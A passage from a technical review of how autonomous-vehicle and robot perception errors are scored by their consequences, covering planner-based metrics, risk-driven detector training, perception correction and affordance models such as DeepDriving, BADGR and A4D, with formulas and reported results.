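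PKL = sum over Δ of D( p(x at t+Δ given true objects) ‖ p(x at t+Δ given detected objects) )

Here x is the car's position, t is the present and Δ is a step into the future. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a distribution Q departs from a distribution P:

D(P ‖ Q) = sum over x of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

Suppose the car has only two possible positions, stopped before a crossing or beyond it. The planner gives stopping a probability of 90% when a pedestrian is in its input and 10% when the detector misses her. The penalty for the miss is 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log(1/9), or about 1.76. If she is standing behind the car and missing her doesn't change the planner's probabilities, the penalty is 0.

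When Philion and colleagues deleted vehicles from the true list of objects, PKL penalized the loss of near and fast vehicles most, while NDS hardly changed. They also asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk which of two sets of detection errors was more dangerous, using 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS disagreed. Of the 730 responses, 79% agreed with PKL. However, the test measured opinions about danger rather than crashes, some comments suggested that workers had not understood the task, and NDS had to be adapted because it isn't designed for two-second clips.

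PKL assumes that other road users don't react to the car. The planner's input also omits object categories. It has eight layers, three for the map and five for the objects' boxes at five moments. PKL therefore wouldn't penalize a detector for calling a pedestrian a traffic cone if the box was right.

### A changed plan is not always a costly one

PKL can also give a miss and a false alarm the same score, even though the miss could kill someone and the false alarm might waste a few seconds. If the crossing is empty and the detector reports a pedestrian, the probability of stopping goes from 10% to 90%, and PKL is again 1.76.

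Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object more generally that the size of a change in plan is a poor guide to what an error costs. A phantom cone may send the car on a long but harmless detour, while a cone reported slightly out of place may make the car swerve a little and hit the real one. Their alternative works with planners that assign a utility to each action in each situation. Let a* be the best action given the true objects. The score is the largest drop in the advantage of a* over any other action a:

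score = min over a of { [EU_det(a*) − EU_det(a)] − [EU_true(a*) − EU_true(a)] }

EU_true is the expected utility given the true objects, and EU_det is the expected utility given the detected ones. In one of the paper's examples, a car 2 metres wide approaches a cone on a road 6 metres wide. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the cone is within a metre of the car's centre line and 0 otherwise. Braking to a halt has a utility of −5 either way. The cone is actually 2 to 3 metres to the left.

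| Reported position of the cone | Driving on | Stopping | Advantage of driving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 m left (correct) | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| 0 to 1 m left | −10 | −5 | −5 |
| 2 to 3 m right | 0 | −5 | 5 |

Reporting the cone 2 metres too far right turns an advantage of 5 into a disadvantage of 5, so the score is −10. Reporting it 5 metres too far right puts it on the other side of the road, where it changes nothing, so the score is 0.

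This score is still the same for the two errors about the child and the plastic bag. With costs of 500 and 1, a miss turns an advantage of 500 for braking into a disadvantage of 1, and a false alarm turns an advantage of 1 for driving on into a disadvantage of 500. Both are changes of −501. To tell the errors apart, engineers have to look up the cost of the chosen action in the true situation. Li and Yang's score does record errors that nearly changed the plan, which a comparison of final plans would leave out.

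Li and Yang's score can also identify the distance at which a miss matters most. In one test, a car travelling at 14 metres per second needed about 30 metres to stop, and the detector missed a stationary obstacle ahead. PKL rated the miss as worse the closer the obstacle was. Li and Yang's score was worst at 30 metres, because at 20 or 25 metres the car would have hit the obstacle even if it had detected it. This ranking makes sense if all collisions are equally bad. But with the same brakes and reaction time, a car that detects an obstacle at 20 metres hits it at about 9 metres per second instead of 14, so a utility that accounts for impact speed would still penalise that miss heavily.

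Ten drivers compared pairs of real scenes on which the scores disagreed. They sided with Li and Yang's score over PKL 61% of the time, and over NDS 82%. The choice of score also affects when to stop training a detector. NDS tended to rise through all 15 passes over the data, but neither of the two planner-based scores improved much after the seventh.

### Scores without a planner

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, object to PKL because it relies on one neural planner, so a bad score could be the planner's fault. They instead learned a cost function from human driving in 128 nuScenes scenes. It adds up terms such as distance from the lane centre, steering and braking effort, and closeness to other road users. Its gradient with respect to each road user's position shows how quickly the cost changes as that position shifts.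 They call this the planning sensitivity and use it to weight an ordinary accuracy score:

weighted score = average over road users of f(sensitivity) × error

In a simulated head-on encounter, two forecasts of the other vehicle's path were equally inaccurate, but the one that veered into the car's path had a sensitivity of 0.90, while the one that veered away had a sensitivity of 0.21. The method takes little computation and works with any existing accuracy score. However, a gradient describes the effect of a small shift in an object's position, whereas a miss removes the object altogether. The method also depends on one style of driving, because its cost function is learned from how particular people drove.

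Physics depends less on driving style. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard the car would have to brake for an object. If the object's speed is constant, the required deceleration is

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

where v is the closing speed, R is the distance and t is a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. Closing at 10 metres per second on something 30 metres away requires about 1.9 metres per second squared. From 15 metres it requires about 4.2, which is uncomfortable. For a missed object, the score is the highest deceleration required at any time during the miss. For a phantom, it is the average deceleration multiplied by how long the phantom lasts, which gives a loss of speed. A third score measures the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the object.

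Kaul and colleagues applied these scores to three detection systems on two data sets and found that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for concern. The true share of harmless errors may be higher, because the filter that selects possible collisions does not use lane information and so includes oncoming traffic on the other side of the road. On nuScenes, about 22% of the missed cars called for braking of at least 4 metres per second squared, but roughly 90% of those were outside the detecting car's path, which leaves about 2% of all missed cars. Some cars outside the path matter, such as one approaching from a side street, so 2% is probably too low an estimate of dangerous misses.

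How long phantoms last can change which system looks better. One system produced 36,239 phantom cars on nuScenes and another produced 40,172, but the first system's phantoms lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more speed loss in total. The absolute figures are less reliable. The worst phantom had a calculated speed loss of 200 metres per second, several times the speed of any car in a city, because the recorded car never slowed down for the phantom and the formula kept adding more braking.

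None of these braking scores accounts for who would be hurt in a collision. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, multiply an object's urgency by the severity of a collision with it, which they estimate from accident statistics that include speed and type of road user. They also count the worst error 16 times and the second worst four times, so that many harmless detections can't hide one dangerous miss. Those multipliers are their own choice, like the entries in a hand-written cost matrix.

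### Which scores predict collisions?

Comparing these scores properly requires a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions change what it sees next. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports such a comparison in simulation. A planner-based score had correlations of 0.78 with driving quality and 0.77 with the number of collisions, but scores based on mAP had stronger correlations. NDS predicted the results better than plain mAP. All the tests used one planner, and a different one might respond to different errors.

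Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, predict the collision rate better with a score based on geometry. The score depends on whether the predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. They average it over categories, then combine it equally with NDS to form NDS-USC. The table shows how strongly each score correlates with the collision rate in closed-loop simulation.

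| Score | Correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| Safety measure alone | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 |

The safety measure alone is hardly better than NDS, so the gain comes from combining them. Correlations like these are imprecise when computed from few detectors. With ten, for instance, the 95% confidence interval around 0.806 would run from about 0.36 to 0.95, which includes 0.925. Still, both studies found that NDS beats mAP, and neither supports replacing ordinary detection scores with a planner-based one.

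### Treating errors as actions

*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) takes the consequences of errors into account during training. Its first example is a pendulum that a motor must keep upright, using camera images. The true state s is the pendulum's angle and speed. The perception system estimates s with an error ε, and a fixed controller chooses the motor's torque from s + ε.

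Corso and colleagues treat the perception error as an action in a Markov decision process, the standard model of a series of decisions, in which an agent's action in each state determines the probabilities of the next state. An imaginary agent chooses the error, the controller responds to the false reading, and the pendulum moves. A rough model of the perception system gives the probability of each error in each state. They can then work backwards from the end of an episode to compute the distribution of future costs that follows any error in any state.

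They summarize this distribution by its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst share of outcomes. Suppose that of 100 equally likely futures, 90 cost nothing, nine cost 10 and one costs 100. The ordinary average is 1.9. With a caution setting α of 0.9, CVaR is the average of the worst ten, which is 19. With α at 0.99 it is 100. A higher α guards against the possibility that the real perception system is worse than the rough model. The risk of an error is then

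ρ(s, ε) = CVaR of the future cost after error ε in state s

Corso and colleagues use this function in two ways. The first adds it to the training loss, with a factor λ that sets its influence:

new loss = usual loss + λ × ρ(s, estimated state − s)

The usual loss penalizes an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size equally, but the added term penalizes the riskier one more. If the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians and the system estimates 0.4, the controller still pushes it back towards upright. If the system estimates 0, the controller does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling. Training with the added term therefore makes unavoidable errors more likely to be on the safer side. The term has no effect in states where every error is equally risky.

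The second use is to choose training examples. Each state is sampled in proportion to the difference between the worst error and no error:

w(s) = max over ε of ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

This weight is low when the pendulum will fall whatever the system reports, and high when a correct reading can still keep it upright. The table shows how many steps the pendulum stayed up, out of a maximum of 500, averaged over five trials.

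| Test | Usual training | Using risk |
|---|---|---|
| Added loss term, 10,000 noisy examples | 234 | 492 |
| Choice of examples, only 50 allowed | 152 | 500 |

These are the best results from five settings of α. The other settings also beat the usual training, but the gains shrank when α was too high. If the pendulum falls in every hypothetical worst case, an accurate reading appears to have no value, so training does little to make the network's readings accurate.

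### The same number of detections, fewer near-collisions

The second example is a simulated aircraft whose camera looks for other aircraft. When the detector finds one, a controller may order a climb or a descent. The only error with a risk cost is a miss. Detection depends on a cut-off, which gives training no useful slope, so Corso and colleagues blend the two outcomes using the network's confidence c:

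risk term = c × risk if detected + (1 − c) × risk if missed

Raising c lowers this term in proportion to the extra risk of a miss. In effect, the network has a cost matrix whose entry for a miss changes with the situation and is highest when the aircraft has just enough time to avoid a collision.

Each detector was tested in 1,000 encounters that would all end in a near-collision if neither aircraft manoeuvred. The added loss term alone gave only a slight improvement. Choosing the training images by risk cut near-collisions by 33%, and using both methods cut them by 37%.

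On a separate set of images with aircraft placed at random, the original detector found 38% of the aircraft and the one trained with both methods found 39%. Precision also barely changed, at 78% and 79%. The second detector found more of the aircraft that mattered but about as many overall, so precision and recall alone would have shown almost no difference between the two.

Corso and colleagues do not establish why the choice of images helped so much more than the loss. New images of critical moments may have helped more because they add information, while a larger penalty only changes how heavily training weights the images the network already has. Such penalties can also lose their effect as large networks train, as Byrd and Lipton found with fixed weights. The pendulum's network was much smaller and its images were noisy, so it could not avoid all errors, and the loss could influence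 where they occurred.

Some of the 33% may come from the risk-based images' resemblance to the test encounters rather than from risk. Those images showed aircraft approaching nearly head-on, with the same range of speeds and headings as in the test encounters, while the original images showed aircraft facing in all directions. Training a third detector on head-on images chosen without regard to risk would show how much the resemblance contributed.

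The method also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the current state. Real misses tend to persist. One car in the recordings used by Kaul and colleagues went undetected for about 16 seconds. A detector that misses 62% of aircraft, independently in each image, would miss the same one ten times in a row less than 1% of the time. If a bright cloud behind the aircraft causes the misses, the chance of ten in a row could be close to 62%. A risk function that assumes independence can therefore badly underestimate the danger of a miss, though a high α partly compensates.

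### Paying more for the near edge

Liao and colleagues use a simpler rule for training, based on the idea that the side of an object nearest the car matters most. Detectors often learn to place boxes by maximizing intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. A box one metre too close and a box one metre too far away have the same IoU, but the second leaves the near edge of the object uncovered. Their ego-centric version, EC-IoU, gives each point of the true box the weight

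weight = (distance to the box's centre / distance to the point)^α

where α is a different setting from the one in CVaR and controls how strongly the near side counts. The score is

EC-IoU = weighted shared area / (weighted true area + predicted area outside the true box)

If a lorry extends from 7 to 13 metres ahead, measured only along the direction of travel, a box from 6 to 12 metres and a box from 8 to 14 metres both have an IoU of 0.71. With α set to 2, the nearer box has an EC-IoU of 0.78 and the farther one 0.63.

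This distinction can change the assessment of a system. At a German intersection, combining a car's lidar with roadside lidar raised the ordinary score for objects visible from the car from 57.0 to 67.5. When Liao and colleagues used EC-IoU to decide which detections were correct, the score rose only from 55.1 to 55.8. The roadside sensors helped the system find objects, but it tended to place them slightly too far from the car.

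The group then added EC-IoU to the training of SparseDrive, an end-to-end system that still detects objects explicitly, so its perception is not learned only through driving decisions. Averaged over ten training runs, the collision rate of the planned paths fell by 29.7%, from 0.111% to 0.078%. Ordinary detection became slightly worse, with NDS falling from 52.4 to 51.5.

That test was open-loop. Liao and colleagues compared planned paths with recorded nuScenes traffic, so other road users couldn't react to the plan, and the car's earlier mistakes didn't affect the situations it faced later. The number of collisions was also small. The whole nuScenes dataset contains about 40,000 labelled moments, and even if the test had used all of them, colliding plans would have fallen from about 44 to 31.

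A planner that improves on an open-loop test can get worse in closed-loop driving. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training raised a planner's open-loop score from 0.698 to 0.809, but in closed-loop simulation its success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. The open-loop score measured each planned path as a whole, but a car follows only the beginning of a path before planning again. A small speed error there hardly affected the score, yet the car repeated it with every new plan. Zhu and colleagues changed the planner's training, not the detector's, so their result doesn't contradict the SparseDrive finding. But it does mean that a 30% reduction in colliding plans is not yet evidence that the car would collide 30% less often.

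### Acting on the riskiest plausible state

A safety team may have to use a detector it can't retrain. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, leave the detector and controller unchanged and insert a correction between them. They start from a perception contract, which specifies, for each true state, a set of outputs that the perception system may give without the controller becoming unsafe. While driving, the car knows the output but not the true state, so they reverse the contract. Given an output y, a second network proposes the set of states that could have produced it. The correction then selects

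the state with the highest risk J(x), among the plausible states x from which safety is still possible

If the detector reports a car 30 metres ahead and the true distance could be anything from 22 to 34 metres, the controller acts as if the car were 22 metres away.

The group ran closed-loop tests in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from a car in front, on three tracks, in six kinds of weather and with three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 combinations were safe. With real detectors, the car crashed or left its lane in 45 of them, all in fog or rain. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of those 45 (73%), and these drives took on average only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

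The safety proof requires the proposed set to always contain the true state. On test data it did so 91.2% of the time, and Miao and colleagues traced the 12 remaining failures to moments when it did not. The method also needs states to be ranked by risk, so that an action that is safe in one state is safe in all less risky ones. Distance to the car in front can usually be ranked this way, since braking early enough for a 22-metre gap is also early enough for a 34-metre one, provided nobody is following closely. Position in the lane is harder to rank, because steering that rescues a car near the left edge could push a car near the right edge out of its lane. If both positions are plausible, the correction has no safe action to choose.

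### When the planner is part of the problem

The main objection to scoring errors this way is that the scores reflect the faults of whichever planner produced them. Li and Yang accept that scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner. In their obstacle test, a second car could brake harder and stop in about 20 metres, so detecting an obstacle at 25 metres would have saved that car but not the first one. The results of Miao and colleagues show a similar dependence across three controllers that differed only in how they steered. Of the 15 failures with each controller, the same correction prevented all 15 with one, 12 with another and six with the third.

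Differences between sound planners are manageable because each car can have its own error costs. A faulty planner is a bigger problem because it can make a serious detection error look minor. With the invented costs for the San Antonio flood, missing deep water raises the cost from 1 to 500 if the planner would have stopped, but only from 400 to 500 if it would have slowed down. Engineers who computed error costs from the planner that slows down would conclude that detecting deep water was not very important. If a planner drove past a loading school bus whether or not the detector reported it, the error cost of missing the bus would be zero.

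Training on such costs could carry the fault into the detector. The engineers might later fix the planner and find that the detector had learned to give water little weight. The added loss can also teach a detector to compensate for a weak controller. If a pendulum's motor responds too gently, exaggerating the lean reduces the risk, but the same exaggeration would make a stronger motor overcorrect.

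Recomputing how much each detection error matters after every change to the planner is quick in small problems. Corso and colleagues needed less than a minute for the pendulum and less than ten seconds for the aircraft, though training each aircraft detector took about 11 hours. Their method relies on a table of possible states, which is impractical for a busy street. Ten road users, each described by four numbers that can each take ten values, would require a table with 10^40 entries. They suggest approximating the table with a neural network but leave that to future work. Each recomputation would also require retesting the detector, which gives up part of the advantage of modular design.

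Scores based on braking distance or the near edge of a bounding box remain valid when the planner changes, as long as the car's brakes stay the same, but they reflect less about the car's intended maneuver. Engineers can also run several planners, including a deliberately cautious one, and score each error by the largest penalty it receives under any of them. A hazard then counts as unimportant only if it affects none of the planners' decisions.

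The safest way to use a planner's costs is to choose training images with them. An added loss term changes what the detector learns to report, but extra images of critical moments still have correct labels. If the planner turns out to be faulty, the training set will have too few images of some hazards, but the detector won't have learned anything false, and engineers can add more images. Choosing images this way also produced most of the improvement in the aircraft test.

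## Affordances: learning what an object or surface allows

The detectors in the previous section still reported objects, even when engineers trained them on the consequences of errors. An affordance model reports possible actions instead. The term comes from the psychologist James Gibson, whose best-known account of it is the 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*. For Gibson, an affordance is something the surroundings allow a particular animal to do. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of water, which allows a fish to swim but not a land animal. Another of its examples is a seat, which is anything a person can sit on above the ground, whatever its shape or colour.

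Engineers hope that affordances will generalise to unfamiliar objects. For example, a network that has learned what can hold a person might recognise an upturned crate as a seat, even if a classifier trained on chairs would miss it.

### A definition with a tolerance

Khetarpal and colleagues turned Gibson's idea into a definition for agents in a Markov decision process. Each action a has an intent, which gives the probabilities of the outcomes the action is meant to produce in each state s. A state affords the action if the actual probabilities are close enough to the intended ones:

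d(intended outcomes of a in s, actual outcomes of a in s) ≤ ε

Here d is the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities), and ε is a tolerance between 0 and 1. The affordance is the set of all state-action pairs that pass this test.

Suppose the intended outcome is for a car to reach the far side of a stretch of standing water, and it succeeds 97% of the time. The distance is ½ × (0.03 + 0.03) = 0.03, so the road affords driving at a tolerance of 0.05 but not at 0.01. The distance is the same whether the other 3% of attempts end with a stalled engine or the car in a creek. The definition measures how often an action fails to do what the agent intended, so a planner still needs a separate penalty for each kind of failure.

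The definition also leaves out whether the action is a good idea. In one of the paper's examples, a coffee machine affords making coffee even if the agent should go to sleep soon. Khetarpal and colleagues define affordances separately from rewards so that an agent can keep its affordances when its rewards change.

Affordances let a planner consider fewer actions and predict the outcomes of only those. The price is some loss of reward if the planner assumes that every action achieves its intent exactly. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that this loss is at most

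2 × ε × γ × R / (1 − γ)²

where ε is now the largest mismatch between intended and actual outcomes, R is the largest possible reward per step, and γ is the discount factor, the value now of one unit of reward a step later. With R = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 1.8 out of a maximum total of 10. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 198 out of a maximum of 100, which guarantees nothing. A car that makes ten decisions a second and cares about the next ten seconds needs a γ of about 0.99, so the theorem offers it little protection.

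A small experiment by Khetarpal and colleagues shows a more practical benefit. An agent moved around a square room divided by a wall. One network, the affordance network, learned which moves would take the agent in the intended direction. A second network learned where the agent would land, using only moves that the first had accepted. The researchers then tested longer moves than any in training. An ordinary predictor, trained on every move, placed the agent on the far side of the wall. The affordance network rejected that move, so the second network made no prediction for it. For the same long move away from the wall, all five affordance-based predictors gave reasonable results, but only one of the five ordinary predictors did.

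The best tolerance also depends on how much data the agent has. On a 19-by-19 grid with only 25 to 200 recorded trajectories, an intermediate tolerance gave the best plans. A looser one left too many actions to learn about, and a stricter one removed useful actions.

In all these tests, people wrote the intents. *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025) automates a later step by prompting an AI model to write code that examines an image of the current state and returns the actions that would achieve a given intent. The agent then doesn't have to find those actions by trial and error, but the code may return the wrong ones if it contains mistakes.

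### The same mug for a hand and a gripper

Affordances depend on the body as well as the object. In the master's thesis *Embodiment Matters* (Delft University of Technology, 2025), Wright measured this for picking up mugs, bottles, bowls, knives and scissors. The human data came from first-person videos that show where a hand touches each object. For the robot, Wright used recordings of its two-fingered gripper's position to find when it had closed on an object, and took the point between the fingers as the point of contact.

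Wright's network receives an image and a code for the body, either a hand or a gripper, and predicts the contact point. Adding the code reduced the error by 25%. Without it, the network has to predict the same point for both bodies, even if they hold a mug in different places. The error was also 68% lower than an established method's, but that method had learned only from human videos. The data set was small, with 1,237 training images and 303 for validation. Wright also used the validation images to choose which version of each network to report, which probably makes all the trained networks look slightly better than they are.

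The same problem applies to vehicles. A network trained on data from a lorry to recognise which water is shallow enough to drive through would be dangerous in a small car.

### Thirteen numbers for a motorway

Early affordance models for driving replaced the list of objects with a few measurements. DeepDriving, by Chen and colleagues, takes one low-resolution camera image and outputs 13 numbers: the car's angle to the road, seven distances to lane markings and five distances to cars ahead. Some of these numbers are inactive at any moment, depending on whether the car is inside a lane or crossing a marking. The model trained on 484,815 images recorded while a person drove in a racing game for 12 hours, and the game supplied the correct values for each image.

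The controller can then be very simple. It steers by

steering = C × (angle − distance from lane centre / road width)

where C depends on the driving conditions, and it sets the speed from the distance to the car ahead.

In the game, DeepDriving's system drove on new tracks without a collision. A network trained to turn images directly into steering commands often hit the car ahead, though it had learned from only about 80,000 images. On real photographs, DeepDriving's system located nearby cars about as accurately as a conventional detector, both with an average error of 6.3 metres, but produced somewhat more false alarms.

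The network's distance estimates were reliable only up to 30 metres. Chen and colleagues considered this enough because their car never exceeded 72 km/h. That range is reasonable for following moving traffic, but a hard stop from that speed at 7 metres per second squared takes about 29 metres even with no reaction time, so the car could hit a stationary obstacle. The system also couldn't see behind the car. After overtaking, it waited for a set time and then assumed the neighbouring lane was clear. More fundamentally, none of the 13 numbers describes a pedestrian, so the controller cannot brake for one.

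*Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments* (Sauer, Savinov and Geiger, 2018) extended the method to towns. Its network uses a short video and a navigation command such as "turn left" to predict six things: whether to make an emergency stop, whether a traffic light is red, the speed limit on any sign, the distance to the car ahead, the car's angle to the road and its distance from the centre line. The last two depend on the command, because a car turning left should follow a different line from one going straight. The training data were about 240,000 images from one town in the CARLA simulator.

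The table shows the results in a new town and new weather, with other cars and pedestrians present. The modular system recognises objects and then plans, and the imitation system learns control commands directly from images.

| | Affordances | Modular | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journeys completed | 64% | 44% | 42% |
| Km per pedestrian hit | 6.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Km per drive onto the pavement | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
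| Km per fixed object hit | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

Affordances helped most with people and other cars. The car still drove onto the pavement, mainly on sharp right turns, and sometimes hit traffic lights there. In one kind of weather, tree shadows on the road distorted its estimate of the centre line, and it drifted off the street.

A network trained on a yes-or-no label for emergency stops can use any evidence that predicts one. In one example, the network reacted to a pedestrian's shadow before the pedestrian came into view. Training a detector to draw boxes around visible people does not encourage this response. But the simulator set the label to "yes" when a car or pedestrian was in a small area directly ahead. Although the label seems to describe a consequence, it depends on these two object categories, so training did not encourage the network to stop for a fallen tree.

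The controller made an emergency stop when the network's output exceeded 0.7, and stopped for a red light above 0.9. Sauer and colleagues set the hazard threshold lower because missing a hazard is worse. They also weighted rare labels more heavily in training, which inflates the output. If hazards appeared in 2% of the training images, for example, an output of 0.7 would correspond to a true probability of about 4.5%. Stopping only above a true probability of 0.7 would treat a needless stop as more than twice as bad as a miss. A 4.5% threshold is more cautious, but still far above the 0.2% threshold in the earlier example of the child and the plastic bag.

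Engineers soon tried to stop choosing the measurements by hand. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) started by giving similar measurements to an agent that learned to drive by trial and error, but its stated ultimate goal was to eliminate the need for hand-engineered affordances. Short lists of indicators have not become the standard way to describe a road, and Autoware and Waymo use fuller descriptions, which can cover situations that nobody anticipated when choosing six or 13 numbers.

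### Space without names

Occupancy prediction represents the whole scene without needing to classify the objects in it. The network divides the space around the car into small cubes and estimates the probability that each is filled. The training labels often come from lidar. A cube is labelled filled if a laser pulse reflected off something inside it, empty if the pulse passed through, and unknown if no pulse reached it. The network can therefore detect an overturned lorry or a fallen tree without having a category for it. Autoware's grid of obstacle probabilities is a two-dimensional version of the same idea.

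A filled cube may be harmless, though, since a car can drive through steam and tall grass. A flooded road, like the one that carried away Waymo's car in San Antonio, may be dangerous even where the cubes are empty, because it can look like a clear, flat surface.

*BADGR* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) had a robot learn from experience which movements would lead to collisions or bumpy rides. The 17-kilogram wheeled robot drove around semi-randomly for 42 hours and labelled its own data. Off-road, it recorded a collision when its motion sensors showed a sudden drop in movement. On all terrain, it recorded a bump when it rocked faster than a set rate. A network trained on this data takes a camera image and a planned sequence of movements, and predicts the robot's position and the risk of a collision or a bumpy ride at each future step.

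The user decides afterwards how much each event matters. At each step, with c the predicted collision probability, b the predicted bumpiness and g the angle away from the goal, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the planner adds up

c + α₁ × [(1 − c) × g + c] + α₂ × [(1 − c) × b + c]

and chooses the movements with the lowest total. The weights α₁ and α₂ set the importance of progress and comfort. A certain collision costs 1 + α₁ + α₂, the highest possible value for a step, so a robot can't make up for a crash by being on course or having a smooth ride at that moment. This keeps the prediction of consequences separate from their cost, as in Elkan's scheme.

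Kahn and colleagues compared BADGR with a planner that treated anything its lidar detected as an obstacle. In an urban setting, both reached the goal in all 25 runs, but BADGR's average bumpiness was 8.7 and the lidar planner's was 13.3. BADGR had learned by itself that paved paths are smoother than grass. Off-road, the lidar planner sometimes turned in a full circle and stopped because tall grass surrounded it. BADGR drove through the grass and almost always reached the goal.

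Experience from one place did not always carry over to another. In one new area, the robot collided in every trial. After three more hours of driving there and retraining, it reached the goal every time.

The method relies on collisions being acceptable, as Kahn and colleagues point out. They may be acceptable for a small robot in a field, but not for a car in a street. Even this robot did not learn from real impacts in urban areas. To avoid damaging property, it recorded a collision when its lidar detected something close by. Its collision labels there therefore came from the same kind of sensor that had registered grass as a wall. None of the tests included moving people or cars.

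*W-RIZZ* (2024) explains that a robot learns more from experience about ground it can cross than about ground it can't, because testing the latter may damage the robot. Some methods therefore treat all unfamiliar ground as impassable, which is cautious but again produces a robot that won't enter tall grass. The opposite risk is that a robot learns that grass is safe and then drives over an animal hidden in it. A motion sensor records the bump to the robot, which may not show whether the robot hurt anything.

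### Where to take hold

Recent work on robot arms uses large pretrained networks instead of experience. In *UAD*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) created training labels without human annotators. They rendered 206 household objects from 14 angles and used an image network to divide each object into regions. They used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to generate tasks for each object and match each task to a region, such as "pouring" to the rim of a mug. They then trained a small network to take an image and an instruction and score each pixel's suitability for the task.

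Tang and colleagues scored the maps by the chance that a randomly chosen pixel inside the correct region would rank above one outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. On computer-generated images of object categories absent from training, the network scored at least 0.92. On photographs of real robot workspaces, it scored 0.840, almost the same as the 0.836 of an existing network that outlines named objects and parts. With these maps as its input, a real robot arm completed 73% of its attempts at three tasks after ten demonstrations of each. The maps show where to act but not how to move, and each is based on a single still image.

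*AFUN* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) added movement to the prediction. From an image with depth and an instruction, the model predicts which part of the object to touch and the path it should then follow, such as the arc of an opening door. The training data track the object instead of the person's hand, because a hand also moves before it touches anything. Over eight test sets, the average overlap between predicted and correct regions was 69.3%, compared with 45.4% for the best competitor.

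*AffordanceVLA* (Yu, You and colleagues, 2026) builds affordances into a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. Before choosing a movement, the model predicts which object to use, where to touch it, and the object's 3D shape and position. It learned this first from 8.8 million labelled examples, then from simulated robot recordings with automatically generated affordance labels, and finally from the target tasks. The table compares it with Pi0, the model it extends, and with the best other model in each of the paper's comparisons.

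| Test | Pi0 | With affordances | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, tasks completed | 94.4% | 95.8% | 95.7% |
| CALVIN, tasks in a row out of five | 3.84 | 4.33 | 4.28 |
| RoboCasa, tasks completed | 62.5% | 65.0% | 66.2% |
| LIBERO-Plus, tasks completed | 45.5% | 62.9% | 84.2% |

The affordance model improved most on LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as lighting, camera angle and the wording of instructions, but it remained far behind Pi0.5, a newer version of its base model. Yu and colleagues attribute its large gains with new cameras and robots mainly to more varied training data.

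The evidence for affordances is stronger on CALVIN. Training Pi0's design on the same robot recordings without affordance labels raised its score only to 3.93, so most of the improvement came from the affordance part. When Yu and colleagues froze that part before the robot training, the score fell to 2.83, well below Pi0's. The affordance predictions were useful only when they were trained together with the movements, which makes them less suitable as an independent check on what the robot is about to do.

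### Grouping objects by function

A4D, a system described by Siva, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are*, makes function the organising principle. It starts from CLIP, a network that converts images and text into points in a common space, where a picture lies near a description that fits it. For each affordance, such as "movable", A4D draws a line from the point for the opposite description, n, to the point for the affordance, y. An image at point z then gets the score

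λ = (z − n) · (y − n) / |y − n|²

which is 0 at the opposite and 1 at the affordance. If the score is above one half, the system treats the object as movable. Siva and colleagues adjusted CLIP with a few hundred labelled images so that objects with the same function end up on the same side, however different they look. They also use separate data to convert scores into calibrated probabilities, which would allow a designer to choose a cut-off based on error costs.

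They compared A4D with GPT-5.4, an older general-purpose OpenAI model that also accepts images. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Objects | Affordances | A4D | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Seen in training | 94.2% | 78.9% |
| New | Seen in training | 86.3% | 79.4% |
| Seen in training | New | 60.8% | 85.4% |
| New | New | 60.5% | 82.5% |

Organising by function helped with new objects, as Gibson's example of seats would suggest, but not with new functions. A4D replaces a fixed list of categories with a fixed list of affordances, and it performs poorly on affordances outside that list. GPT-5.4 has no such list, but while A4D took 22 milliseconds per answer, GPT-5.4 took about 2.6 seconds, long enough for a car at 40 mph to travel nearly 50 metres.

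The system can learn new affordances after its original training. With 16 labelled examples, accuracy on an affordance left out of that training rose from about 70% to more than 92%. But after three rounds of training on all the available examples of new affordances, accuracy on the original ones fell from 98.5% to 57.9%. Adding a new hazard to such a system could make it worse at recognizing old ones, so engineers would have to retest everything after each addition.

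When A4D encounters something its affordances don't cover, a general model proposes a new affordance and labels examples of it. The model is instructed to judge whether the object would work for "a mobile manipulation robot", and the instructions list both a four-legged robot without an arm and a robot arm with a gripper as examples. Only the robot arm can pick up a mug, so the labels don't capture the difference that Wright measured. The model is also instructed to treat "probably yes" as yes, which may be harmless for "stackable" but would be a poor default for "safe to drive through".

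### Possible, permitted and safe

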